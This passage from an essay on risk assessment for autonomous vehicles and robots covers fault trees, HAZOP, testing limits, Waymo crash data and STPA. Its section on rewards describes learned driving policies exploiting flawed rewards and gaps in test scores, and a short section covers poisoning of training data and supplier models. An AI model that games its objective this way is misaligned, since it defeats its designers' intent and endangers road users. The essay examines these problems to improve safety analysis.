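Redundancy does not help here, because a second copy of the controller would ignore the same pedestrian. Some engineers have tried to solve this by having several teams write separate versions of a program and combining their outputs by vote. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined this idea in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They accept that hardware in separate boxes with separate power supplies can fail nearly independently, but they find no good reason to expect the same of programs. They describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson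 ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Those were programming errors, which separate teams may make in different places. But all the teams work from the same specification. If it contains the wrong confidence threshold, every version that follows it correctly will too, so voting among them will not catch the error.

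The mathematics allows an analyst to add the fog to the fault tree, but it is hard to know that it belongs there. A team that did know would probably change the controller rather than leave a probability of 10⁻³ in its safety documents. Most fault trees therefore omit specification flaws, either because nobody has noticed them or because someone has already fixed them.

### Hazard and operability studies

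Chemical engineers at the British company ICI developed HAZOP in the 1960s. A team divides the drawing of a plant into sections and records the design intent of each. For a reactor at Moerdijk, the intent might have been to keep enough ethylbenzene flowing to warm and wet the catalyst. The team then combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "as well as" with variables such as flow, temperature and pressure to identify deviations such as "no flow". For each deviation that makes sense, it records the possible causes, the consequences, the existing safeguards and any action needed.

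Unlike an FMEA, a HAZOP can find hazards that don't involve a broken part. For example, the flow may be too low because a pump has failed, but also because an operator has set a valve wrongly or a procedure has left out a step. This makes HAZOP better at finding problems in how a plant operates.

The HAZOP prompt "less flow" would have led a team at Moerdijk to the dry patches in the catalyst bed. If everyone on the team believed that ethylbenzene was inert, they might have recorded uneven heating as the consequence and moved on. The prompt "as well as" could have led someone to ask what other reactions might occur, and a chemist who knew about the new pellets might have given the right answer. A HAZOP team could find such a flaw, but whether it does depends heavily on who is on it.

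HAZOP works best when the design intent is safe and danger comes from departing from it. Part of the design intent for Waymo's cars was to keep out of the way of priority vehicles. A team using HAZOP's guide words would consider a car that moved too late or not at all. The danger instead came from cars that moved out of the way as intended while a school bus was loading.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

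Probabilistic risk assessment combines these pieces into an estimate of how often accidents will happen. Analysts list the events that could start an accident and estimate how often each occurs. They then draw an event tree, which branches according to whether each safeguard works, and often use fault trees to find the probabilities of the branches. Multiplying the starting event's frequency by the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of that sequence, and adding the frequencies of the sequences that end in an accident gives the total. In nuclear power, where the US regulator began using the method in 1975, analysts usually estimate the frequency of damage to the reactor core.

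A simplified version of the 737 MAX problem shows how the multiplication can go wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a faulty sensor makes the aircraft push its nose down once in 100,000 flight hours, and that pilots fail to correct this one time in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour. Someone might get a failure rate like one in 1,000 from simulator sessions in which nothing else is wrong. In the real accidents, the same sensor also set off other alerts. If pilots failed one time in three under those conditions, the accident rate would be more than 300 times as high.

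Here the analysts' estimate is wrong even though they listed the right sequence, because the event that starts the accident also weakens the safeguard. Each branch in a probabilistic assessment needs a probability that holds in the circumstances leading to it. The assessment also needs a complete list of sequences, because the total leaves out the risk from any sequence that nobody thought of.

### How much testing can prove

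An alternative to predicting accidents is to run the system and count them. Suppose a car drives n miles without a fatal crash. If its true rate of fatal crashes is r per mile, the chance of this is (1 − r)ⁿ, or about e^(−rn), which falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. So, with 95 per cent confidence, the true rate is no higher than about 3/n.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock used this reasoning to estimate how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show a rate no worse than that, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20 per cent requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which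 would take the same fleet 400 years to drive.

Less severe outcomes are easier to measure because they are more common. American drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to match them.

Aircraft have a much stricter target. Human driving at 25 mph causes about 3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths an hour, while Butler and Finelli considered systems whose probability of failure must not exceed 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. One such system would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

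They also considered whether engineers could fix each fault as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent over six versions. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but finding the twenty-third fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing can be practical for systems that rarely have to act. If a program receives only one input a month and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the testing takes 16 days. Some emergency shutdown systems might meet these conditions, but cars and aircraft do not, because their software acts many times a second.

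All these calculations apply to one unchanging system in one set of conditions. A software release can change both. Waymo's cars had driven many miles before the release of August 2025, but nobody could tell from those miles how the new predictions would affect the cars' behaviour around school buses. A developer can reasonably argue that the earlier miles should count for something because most of the software is the same. How much they should count depends on whether the change made the system less safe in a rare context, which is what the developer needs to find out.

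Laboratory tests also have the limit of all verification: if the testers mark the results against a flawed specification, the dangerous output passes.

### What crash records show

Crash records avoid this problem because a collision counts whether or not anyone foresaw its cause. This is a strong reason to judge robotaxis by their outcomes, which so far are good. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

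| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury reported | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo takes its crash figures for human drivers from police reports. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and adjusts the all-injury figure because people do not report every crash. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach for the first 56.7 million miles.

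The 95 per cent reduction implies about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number, but even allowing for chance, the reduction is probably between 85 and 99 per cent.

Waymo chose its own method, so an independent check is valuable. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove between 2021 and 2024. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. Robotaxi companies had to report even tiny scrapes, so the researchers read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. By this standard, Waymo had 64 crashes, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers.

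Some of the detailed results were inconclusive. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on only two crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 per cent higher, based on three crashes, and the true rate could have been from about 60 per cent lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo's newer data cover more than five times the distance and show 86 per cent fewer crashes that injure cyclists than human drivers have, which mostly resolves the doubt about cyclists.

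Part of the difference from human drivers comes from what the comparison includes. The human average covers drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that only matched it would be "somewhere between drunk and sober" (Goodall, 2021). Robotaxis also often travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in its car, and crashes in which they deploy are also down by 82 per cent. This makes it unlikely that empty cars explain much of the result.

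Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison of deaths alone. Its total is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure requires no deaths and an unchanging system, and Waymo combines the results of all its software releases. Recent releases have driven far fewer miles. Quartz (2026) put the total at over 220 million miles through March, so the cars drove roughly 50 million in the next three months. Even if none of those miles had involved a death, they would show only that the death rate was below about 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the national human rate.

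An average can also hide a serious problem in a rare context. Suppose a car is 80 per cent safer than human drivers almost everywhere, but on one mile in 10,000 it crashes at 100 times the average human rate. Its overall crash rate rises from 20 per cent of the human rate to 21 per cent, a difference that would be hard to notice. In 271 million miles, it would drive about 27,000 miles in this context. At 100 times Waymo's human benchmark for serious crashes, the expected number of serious crashes in those miles is 0.6, so it is more likely than not that none would have happened yet.

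The school-bus flaw was even harder to see in the averages because it had led to no reported collisions and so added nothing to the crash rate. The problem in motorway construction zones would not have appeared either, because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets.

Researchers could look for such problems by sorting crashes by context, but they would also need to know how many miles the cars drove in each context. Teoh and colleagues could not find mileage even for driving in the dark or on wet roads. So although crash records are good evidence that Waymo's cars have prevented many injuries, they are much weaker evidence of what the cars will do near a particular school.

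### Comparing 97 per cent with one in a billion

Learned components add accuracy scores to these assessments. The National Academies contrast an image classifier that labels 97.0 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly with the error rate of 10⁻⁹ commonly required of safety-critical systems. They conclude that current machine learning methods cannot close this gap alone, so engineers must design systems that are more reliable than their learned parts.

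The conclusion is right, but the two numbers measure different things. The accuracy score measures errors per picture. The National Academies give no unit for 10⁻⁹, though in aviation it usually means catastrophic failures per flight hour. Many ImageNet errors, such as confusing two breeds of dog, would also be harmless on a road. The 97.0 per cent comes from a 2019 paper and appears to be the share of pictures for which the right label was among the model's five best guesses. If so, the score for the first guess alone would be considerably lower.

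Converting an error rate per picture into a failure rate per hour requires an assumption about how errors are related. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, so a 3 per cent error rate means 1,080 mistakes an hour. If those mistakes were independent, the chance of missing the same pedestrian in five pictures in a row would be 0.03⁵, or about 2 in 100 million. But whatever hides the pedestrian in one picture may well hide them in the next four. If it does, the chance of missing them in all five is still 3 per cent, which is probably closer to the truth for a child in fog.

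The National Academies suggest adding sensors such as radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, for cases where cameras fail. This should help, but as in the fault tree, the size of the benefit depends on common causes. For example, thick fog can impair both cameras and lidar. No practical amount of testing can confirm a rate of 10⁻⁹, so engineers have to support that figure with arguments about the design, and those arguments can also contain specification flaws.

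### The case for keeping the numbers

Defenders of probabilistic risk assessment can accept most of these criticisms and reply that they concern what analysts put into the method. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) aim to extend the method to general-purpose AI systems. They agree that the usual approach of combining the failure rates of parts does not work well for neural networks, which engineers cannot easily divide into parts with known functions. An AI system may also find ways to cause harm that its designers did not anticipate.

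Their framework therefore starts with a broad list of a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to the outside world, which assessors use to think of hazards. The assessors trace how each hazard could lead to harm and record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate. Where data are scarce, they estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than as precise values.

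Bands would be precise enough for the fog example. Even if analysts could say only that the car would meet such fog between once every 100 hours and once every 10,000 hours, the lower rate would still be 100 times the computer's failure rate, so they would know which problem to fix first. But someone would still have to think of the fog. The framework's prompts concern harm to society from general-purpose AI, not the behaviour of a particular car on a particular road, so an assessor of robotaxis would need a different list.

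Numbers help most in ranking hazards. A qualitative analysis of a complicated system can identify hundreds of ways the system could kill someone, and severity alone cannot rank them. Leveson's approach leaves probability out of the definition of risk, so it gives a company little help in deciding which of two fatal hazards should get its limited engineering time. British safety law requires companies to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, so a company must also judge whether a further safeguard is worth its cost. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that measuring software reliability helps companies make that judgment, and that companies that only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

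Both sides accept that some measurement is possible. Ashmore claims only that such measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case and probably impractical in others. Littlewood, one of the critics, holds in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim scientifically are "relatively modest", which still leaves room for useful estimates. A company can easily measure a context that arises once in 1,000 hours from its own driving records. Once its engineers have listed possible conflicts between requirements, they can count how often each situation occurs and use those rates to decide which conflicts to fix before the next release.

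## What learned components add to the problem

Traditional risk assessment misses many flaws even in conventional software, where engineers can read the rules. When a learned component replaces those rules, a specification can go wrong in more ways. Some are old problems that learning makes worse, and a few hardly exist without it. Each undermines an assumption behind FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP or probabilistic risk assessment.

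### Training examples as requirements

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called weights, until its outputs match a set of examples. Developers choose the examples and a measure of error, and the model's behaviour follows from those choices. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, call this an inductive specification. If the examples omit something or include something by accident, the specification does too.

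In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) measured the effect of one such accident on a low-cost robot arm. Several kinds of model learned to imitate recordings of an operator steering the arm by remote control to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. Each recording began with a short pause before the operator moved. One kind of model, Diffusion Policy, learned the pause so well that in 96 per cent of runs the arm never left its resting position. When Cowling cut the pauses from the training data, success rose from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70.

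Nobody had thought to require that the arm start moving. Tests on other recordings could not reveal the problem, because the operator eventually moved in all of them.

FMEA and HAZOP both need a description of what the system should do, which a learned component may not have. The National Academies propose specifying how much training data a component needs and what kinds of variation the data must cover. Such a specification would help with detecting children in fog if it included variation in pedestrian size and weather.

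### Equal scores, different behaviour

Developers usually test a finished model on examples kept out of training. Many different sets of weights can do equally well on this test and still behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. It arises partly because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so running the same program twice on the same data produces two different models.

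Cowling trained a robot model called SmolVLA four times on the same 200 demonstrations, changing only the random choices. The four versions differed by about 1 per cent in their error on held-out recordings. On the real arm, they started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten runs. Ten runs per version is a small sample, but chance alone would rarely produce such a wide spread.

Driving models show the same pattern in simulation. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) describes two models with similar errors on recorded drives, one of which drove successfully while the other crashed in every trial. A brief steering error in a turn barely changes the average error but can put the car off the road. The car's mistakes also change what its camera captures next, which never happens in a recording. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar,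 2025) reports that, in more complicated simulated towns, errors on recordings predicted driving performance even less well than earlier studies had found. Giving more weight to errors where the model was uncertain improved the correlation by over 13 per cent, and by more on a small real vehicle.

Even in a simulator, testing only one training run is not enough to establish whether a training method produces safe systems. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), repeated runs of one method produced simulated drivers with catastrophe rates from 8 to 50 per cent on the easiest setting.

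Reliability engineers assume that parts of the same type are interchangeable, so they can test a sample of valves and apply the failure rate to the rest of the batch. Copies of one trained network are identical, but a network retrained on the same data is more like a new design than another valve from the batch.

### Inputs that differ from the training data

A test score applies to inputs like those in the test. After deployment, a car may drive in new cities, its cameras may get dirty, and road layouts change. Kroll and Berzins point out that it is hard to know when a data set has gone out of date.

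Some tests also make models look better prepared for new places than they are. NAVSIM, a widely used test for driving models, uses recordings from real cars. A model plans the next four seconds of driving, and a program scores the plan out of 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and driving comfortably. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6 per cent of the test scenes lay within four metres of a training scene. They divided the data again so that training and test scenes came from different places, then compared models trained on each version by testing them on the same scenes.

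The three models with cameras or other sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower when they had not trained on the places in the test. A model without sensors, which could not recognise a place, lost only 1.5 points. For the model whose average fell by 6.1 points, the share of plans that scored zero almost doubled, from 5.4 to 10.6 per cent.

Poor images can also change how models rank. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 driving models on clear images and on the same images with artificial snow. The snow changed the order of 17 of the 55 possible pairs of models. One model held its score partly by making little use of the camera, so a small loss in bad conditions is not always a good sign.

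These results use real recordings but calculated collisions. They still cast doubt on the assumption, common in fault trees, that a failure rate measured in one setting will hold in another. The National Academies add that a detector for unfamiliar inputs depends on training data varying in all the important ways, which nobody can check before deployment.

### Rewards that leave something out

Some components learn by trial and error, usually in simulation, through a method called reinforcement learning. Designers write a reward function that gives points for what happens at each step, and training adjusts the component's weights to maximize the total. The reward function is a requirement in numerical form, and the component neither gains nor loses points for anything the function leaves out.

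Suppose a car earns one point per kilometre and loses 100 points for a crash. A car that crashes once every 100 kilometres scores the same as one that stays parked, and a car that crashes once every 200 kilometres scores better than both. For driving to score better than staying parked only when crashes are rarer than one per million kilometres, the penalty would have to be a million points.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied this kind of check to published research in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them in detail, often writing to the researchers for missing information. For nine of the ten, they could compare the scores for a car that crashed halfway through its trip and a car that never left its parking place. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score.

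They also calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked would score higher than driving under each of the nine reward functions. Even under the strictest, driving would still have scored higher for a car that crashed at 2,000 times the rate they estimated for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17.

Another common problem was rewarding a way of driving instead of its results. Thirteen of the 19 papers did this, for example by giving points for staying near the middle of the lane. One reward function penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from someone behaving unpredictably at the roadside. All eight research teams that described their design process adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This can hide a flaw until the car meets a situation the trials did not include.

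The sample consists of research papers, and one of the nine reward functions was for a racing game, so the study does not show what robotaxi companies use. Designers also have a practical reason to keep penalties small, because a car that still drives badly may learn not to move if the crash penalty is too large. *DriveMind* (2025) reports this result for two training methods whose reward contained only penalties. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

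Newer driving models still have the problem in subtler forms. Fu and colleagues compared four models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded the NAVSIM score, and all four scored higher afterwards. But the reward did not include consistency between successive plans, which affects how jerky the ride is. On consistency, two related models fell from above 85 points to 27.5 and 21.5, a third fell from 63.7 to 19.7, and the fourth hardly changed. The three models that fell also scored worse on a broader measure that included consistency.

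Using a test score as a reward can also train a system to exploit gaps in the test. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a score that checks a car's planned position only after three and five seconds, so the path can deviate between those points without penalty. For training, the researchers checked the position every second instead. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) objects to combining all objectives into one number, because the sum loses their order of priority. In the example above, enough kilometres can outweigh any crash.

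Designers can also check a reward function against people's judgements before training. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well the two agree, though its reliability depends on the preferences people give. The evidence on rewards comes mainly from simulation and recorded drives. Flawed rewards present the same difficulty for HAZOP as the Waymo school bus case, because a car that maximises a flawed reward is doing what its designers specified.

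### Errors that happen together

Fault trees often assume that components fail independently. Shared training can break that assumption, just as mud covering both sensors can. Two networks with different designs can make the same mistakes if they learned from the same pictures, or if the same people labelled the pictures with the same idea of what counts as a pedestrian. A second network may therefore help much less than a second brake circuit.

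A fleet multiplies the effect, because every car runs the same model. Suppose 1,000 cars drive through a storm, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, one car fails on average, and the chance that ten or more fail is about one in ten million. If the cars share a flaw that this storm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering, either all of them fail or none do. The average is still one failure, but a city's emergency services can cope with one stopped or crashed car far more easily than with 1,000.

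Real fleets fall between these extremes. For example, seven Waymo cars drove into construction lanes on the same day. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure, that organisations that seem independent can also fail together if they use the same supplier's model. But one good update can repair every copy of a shared model.

### Retraining one part

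Engineers tune the parts of a system to work together. In the braking car, someone chose the 50 per cent threshold to suit a particular detector. Suppose a new detector makes fewer mistakes but gives lower confidence estimates, so a child who used to score 60 per cent now scores 45. Because the controller still uses the old threshold, the car no longer brakes for that child, even though the detector has improved.

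Waymo's August 2025 release had this kind of effect when a new prediction method brought two existing requirements into conflict around school buses. Cowling's robot arm shows that the usual tests may give little warning. Cowling retrained two of the models that had rarely moved the arm, this time averaging their weights during training. The error on held-out recordings changed by no more than 1.5 per cent, but the arm started in 12 of 20 runs instead of 2 of 20. Cowling could not tell whether the averaging or ordinary variation between training runs made the difference, but a safety engineer would have to repeat the physical tests in either case.

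A later stage of training can also undo an earlier one. Fu and colleagues trained a model on blurred and darkened images until such images lowered its score by only 0.38 points. Reinforcement learning on clear images then raised its overall score, but the drop on degraded images grew to 0.84 points. In blurred scenes, the model made more progress but left less margin before a collision.

Companies save work by reusing the analysis of unchanged parts. This is safe only if they know what each part relies on from the others, and they rarely record how a controller depends on a detector's particular errors.

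### People who supervise the system

An FMEA often lists a human as the safeguard against a learned component's mistakes, and a probabilistic assessment gives that person a fixed chance of failing. Kroll and Berzins argue that human supervisors do worse than designers expect because they lose track of what mode the machine is in, come to depend on it, tire of watching it and lose skills they no longer practise.

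A human supervisor's reliability depends on the machine's. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and an alert driver catches 90 per cent of those misses, so together they miss one in 10,000. An improved detector misses one in 10,000, but the driver now trusts it and catches only half of its misses, so together they miss one in 20,000. Making the detector ten times better has only halved the rate of missed pedestrians.

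These numbers are illustrative, but the Uber operator in Tempe, who was watching television when the car needed help, shows how far attention can fall. Learned components make the supervisor's job harder because their mistakes do not match what people find difficult. A driver who has seen a car handle a crowded junction will expect it to notice a child on an empty street, but it may not.

### Attackers

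Attackers can manipulate what a system senses, the data it learns from, or the models and software its makers buy from suppliers. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a review of resilience in cyber-physical systems, describes research in which physical interference with a motion sensor destabilized a drone without changing its software. Interference with training data or a supplier's model happens earlier and can be harder to notice, and Thapa and colleagues point out that it may affect many operators at once.

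Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often events occur by chance. If a car's detector fails on one picture in a million, that rate is little help in estimating the risk from someone who has found such a picture and can show it to the car at will.

### Is any of this new?

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI accidents, like earlier disasters, come from interactions between technology, people and organisations. They reject the idea that AI is so new that safety engineering must start again. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that FMEA and fault trees fit software badly, whether or not it learns, because they were built for random breakdowns. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause which only a design change can remove.

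Most of the eight problems have older equivalents. The rental cars on the ferry were operating outside the conditions their designers assumed, identical copies of any program share its bugs, and pilots misjudged automation long before aircraft used neural networks. Bulusu gives a close parallel to retraining. A drone can become unstable under a heavier load unless someone adjusts its controller, and changing only how often a controller takes measurements can make a stable system unstable.

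Learned components differ from conventional software mostly in how engineers can find and repair a flaw. Boeing's engineers could read the rule that made MCAS depend on one sensor, but a pedestrian detector that misses children contains no such rule to read. Large conventional programs are also too long for anyone to understand completely, but a programmer can usually trace a particular output to the lines that produced it and change them. Retraining a network to fix one mistake changes weights that also affect its other behaviour.

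Underspecification has no good equivalent in conventional software either. Compiling the same code twice does not normally produce one program that starts the robot every time and another that starts it in only two of ten attempts. People have always found ways around the targets their managers set, but reinforcement learning searches for high scores automatically and makes far more attempts than a person could. Kroll and colleagues are right about how accidents happen, so engineers can keep the systems view of safety. They still need new evidence about the learned parts, because reading the design and testing one version prove less about those parts than about conventional software.

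### End-to-end driving models and robot foundation models

In a modular driving system, one part detects objects, another predicts their movements and a third plans the route. Engineers can set requirements for the information that passes between these parts, and investigators can use it after a crash. The NTSB used it to establish that Uber's software had switched its classification between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". An end-to-end model uses one network to turn camera images into a planned path, and may produce no record of such intermediate results.

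Many of the newest research models are vision-language-action models. Developers take a foundation model, trained on large collections of images and text, and train it further to drive or move a robot. These models now do well on standard tests. Fu and colleagues report a NAVSIM score of 91.27 out of 100 for their model, and the five best earlier models lie within 0.83 points of each other. Such small gaps mean little, because some researchers add 0.9 to 1.3 points by letting a model make six plans and counting only the best one, chosen using the correct answer.

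It is also hard to tell what these models use to plan. Some of the models that Poh and colleagues tested drew roads that no camera could see, because they had memorised the places. According to Poh and colleagues, an earlier study concluded that memorising was unlikely to explain planning performance, since one model had done no worse in Pittsburgh after training without that city. When Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other models on recorded scenes, both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh. The earlier study had used partly artificial images, so each result may be right for its own test.

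Engineers can train an end-to-end model to produce extra outputs, such as a map, and set requirements for those outputs. But when Poh and colleagues removed the map from training, the model's advantage in places it had seen before did not shrink. Checking that the map is correct may therefore reveal little about what the model's plan depends on.

Engineers can still set requirements for outward behaviour. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) tested whether simulated drivers stopped at gaps too narrow to pass and continued through wider ones. The model with the fourth-highest driving score made the fewest correct decisions, with an accuracy of 26 per cent. The driving score did not reflect this because scraping past an obstacle could earn as many points as stopping.

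How reliably a robot carries out a written instruction can depend on how its model was trained, even though the instruction may look like a requirement. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) instructed a foundation model called π0.5 to pick up the green ball and ignore two red ones, and adapted it to the task in two ways. With the same instruction, training a small set of added weights gave 4 successes in 110 runs, while retraining the whole part that produces movements gave 130 in 200.

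The same experiment shows why developers want these models. With only 12 demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded in 16 of 40 runs, while a smaller model trained from scratch succeeded in 1 of 40. With 100 demonstrations, the smaller model did better than π0.5, succeeding in 37 of 40. The experiment covered one task on one cheap arm, so it is weak evidence about the best commercial robots.

Having fewer interfaces also has a safety benefit. Uber's system discarded Herzberg's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her, and a model that passes no classifications between parts cannot fail in quite that way. Kroll and colleagues reply that putting everything into one model hides the interactions without removing them. Engineers can still limit where a car run by a single model drives and have a separate runtime monitor reject dangerous plans, but a monitor that has to recognise a child in fog needs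 its own detector and training data.

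## STPA step by step, worked on a robotaxi and a school bus

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses people want to prevent, whereas traditional risk assessment starts from parts that can fail or from departures from a design. Analysts work out which states of the whole system could lead to those losses, which commands could put the system into those states, and why a controller might give such a command. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology based the method on a general theory of accidents, which explains its focus on commands.

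### STAMP: safety as a control problem

Most older methods treat an accident as a chain of events. In Leveson and Thomas's example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, and the tank bursts under pressure and throws out fragments. Engineers prevent this kind of accident by breaking the chain, for example with thicker metal or a barrier around the tank.

Leveson's theory, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a result of how the parts of a system interact, so engineers cannot assess it one part at a time. They have to keep the behaviour of the whole system within limits, called safety constraints. For example, if every airline chose its own times and routes, too many aircraft might try to land at Chicago at 5 pm, which would be dangerous even if each one were flown well. Air traffic control prevents this by enforcing a minimum distance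 between aircraft.

In STAMP, losses happen when nothing adequately enforces a constraint. A backup part, a maintenance procedure, a regulator or an insurer can provide enforcement, but the basic unit is always a control loop, like the one in the braking car. The controller, which can be a person or software, chooses its commands using a process model, its estimate of the current state of the thing it controls. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) lists four conditions for control, from the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby. The controller needs a suitable goal, the power to affect the process, a way to observe it and a model of it.

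The Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999, probably crashed because of a false process model. Its software was meant to shut off the descent engines when sensors on the legs detected touchdown. These sensors also produced a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. Engineers expected this signal, but it was not in the software requirements. Leveson and Thomas suggest that it was left out because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. The programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software treated the false signal as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

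No part of the lander failed, but a broken sensor could have produced the same false signal with the same result. STAMP can therefore describe accidents with and without component failures in the same terms. Leveson and Thomas also write that the model omits no causes. That makes it hard to test, because no accident could refute a theory that can describe every accident. A better test is whether analysts who use it find flaws that others miss.

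### Step one: losses, hazards and constraints

Waymo's school-bus recall is a useful worked example because the company has explained the flaw. A rule for getting out of the way of priority vehicles overrode the duty to wait. The example relies on hindsight, so a real analysis would be harder. Waymo has not published its detailed software design, so the parts and commands below are a simplified guess.

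The analysis begins with a list of losses, which can include anything stakeholders find unacceptable. A robotaxi company might list death or injury, property damage, failure to complete a journey and loss of its permission to operate. Analysts then list the hazards that could lead to these losses and restate each hazard as a system constraint that rules it out.

| Hazard | Possible losses | System constraint |
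|---|---|---|
| The robotaxi passes a school bus while children may be crossing the road | Death or injury, loss of permission to operate | The robotaxi must not pass a school bus while children may be crossing |
| The robotaxi is too close to a person or object to avoid a collision | Death or injury, damage to property | The robotaxi must keep far enough away to avoid a collision |
| The robotaxi blocks a vehicle that has priority | Death or injury if an ambulance arrives late, loss of permission to operate | The robotaxi must not block vehicles that have priority |

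Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards at this stage. "Prediction error" would not qualify, for the same reason as "brake failure", and neither would "the car drives unsafely", because it does not define "unsafe". Analysts can also add constraints that limit the harm once a hazard has occurred. For example, if the car does start to pass a loading bus, it must detect this and act to protect the children.

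Two constraints in the table may conflict when a car stops in front of a school bus. Waymo counts school buses among the vehicles with priority, so the car might violate one constraint by waiting and the other by moving.

The law helps settle which should take priority. Every US state requires drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus on two-lane roads without a median, according to Education Week (2026), though the rules for wider and divided roads vary. The Texas law that the NTSB cites covers drivers who fail to remain stopped as well as those who never stop.

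A car cannot directly observe whether children are about to cross, so its designers have to rely on the bus's flashing red lights and stop arm. This assumes that the bus driver keeps the signals on until every child is off the road. Analysts should write the assumption down, because a child who has dropped a glove may run back after the lights go off.

### Step two: the control structure

Next, analysts draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Controllers with more authority go nearer the top. Arrows pointing down show commands, and arrows pointing up show feedback. In words, a simple version for the robotaxi might be as follows.

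| Controller | Commands or answers it gives | Information it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Release managers | Approve or withdraw software, restrict where cars drive | Test results, incident reports, police citations |
| Remote assistant | Answers questions from the car | The question, live pictures from the car |
| Planner | Tells the vehicle to proceed, stop or steer | Nearby objects, the bus's signals, predictions, the assistant's answers |
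| Vehicle's own controls | Operate the motor, brakes and steering | Speed, wheel movement, steering angle |

The predictor, another part of the software, sends the planner forecasts of what other road users will do, for example that a bus is about to pull away. These forecasts aren't commands, so analysts can show them with a sideways arrow.

The diagram shows functions rather than wiring, so a single arrow is enough at first for a remote assistant's answer, even if that answer passes through several computers and a mobile network. The arrow does not guarantee that the message arrives, that it is correct or that anyone obeys it. Later steps examine how each of these can fail.

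Analysts check that each controller has the information its responsibilities require. The planner must stay stopped for a loading school bus, so it needs information about whether the vehicle ahead is a school bus and whether its signals are active. It must also keep out of the way of priority vehicles, so it needs information about whether the car is blocking one. The car can usually detect flashing lights, but whether it is blocking a priority vehicle depends partly on a forecast of where that vehicle's driver wants to go. A careful analyst would ask why the planner should ever give an uncertain forecast more weight than a visible signal.

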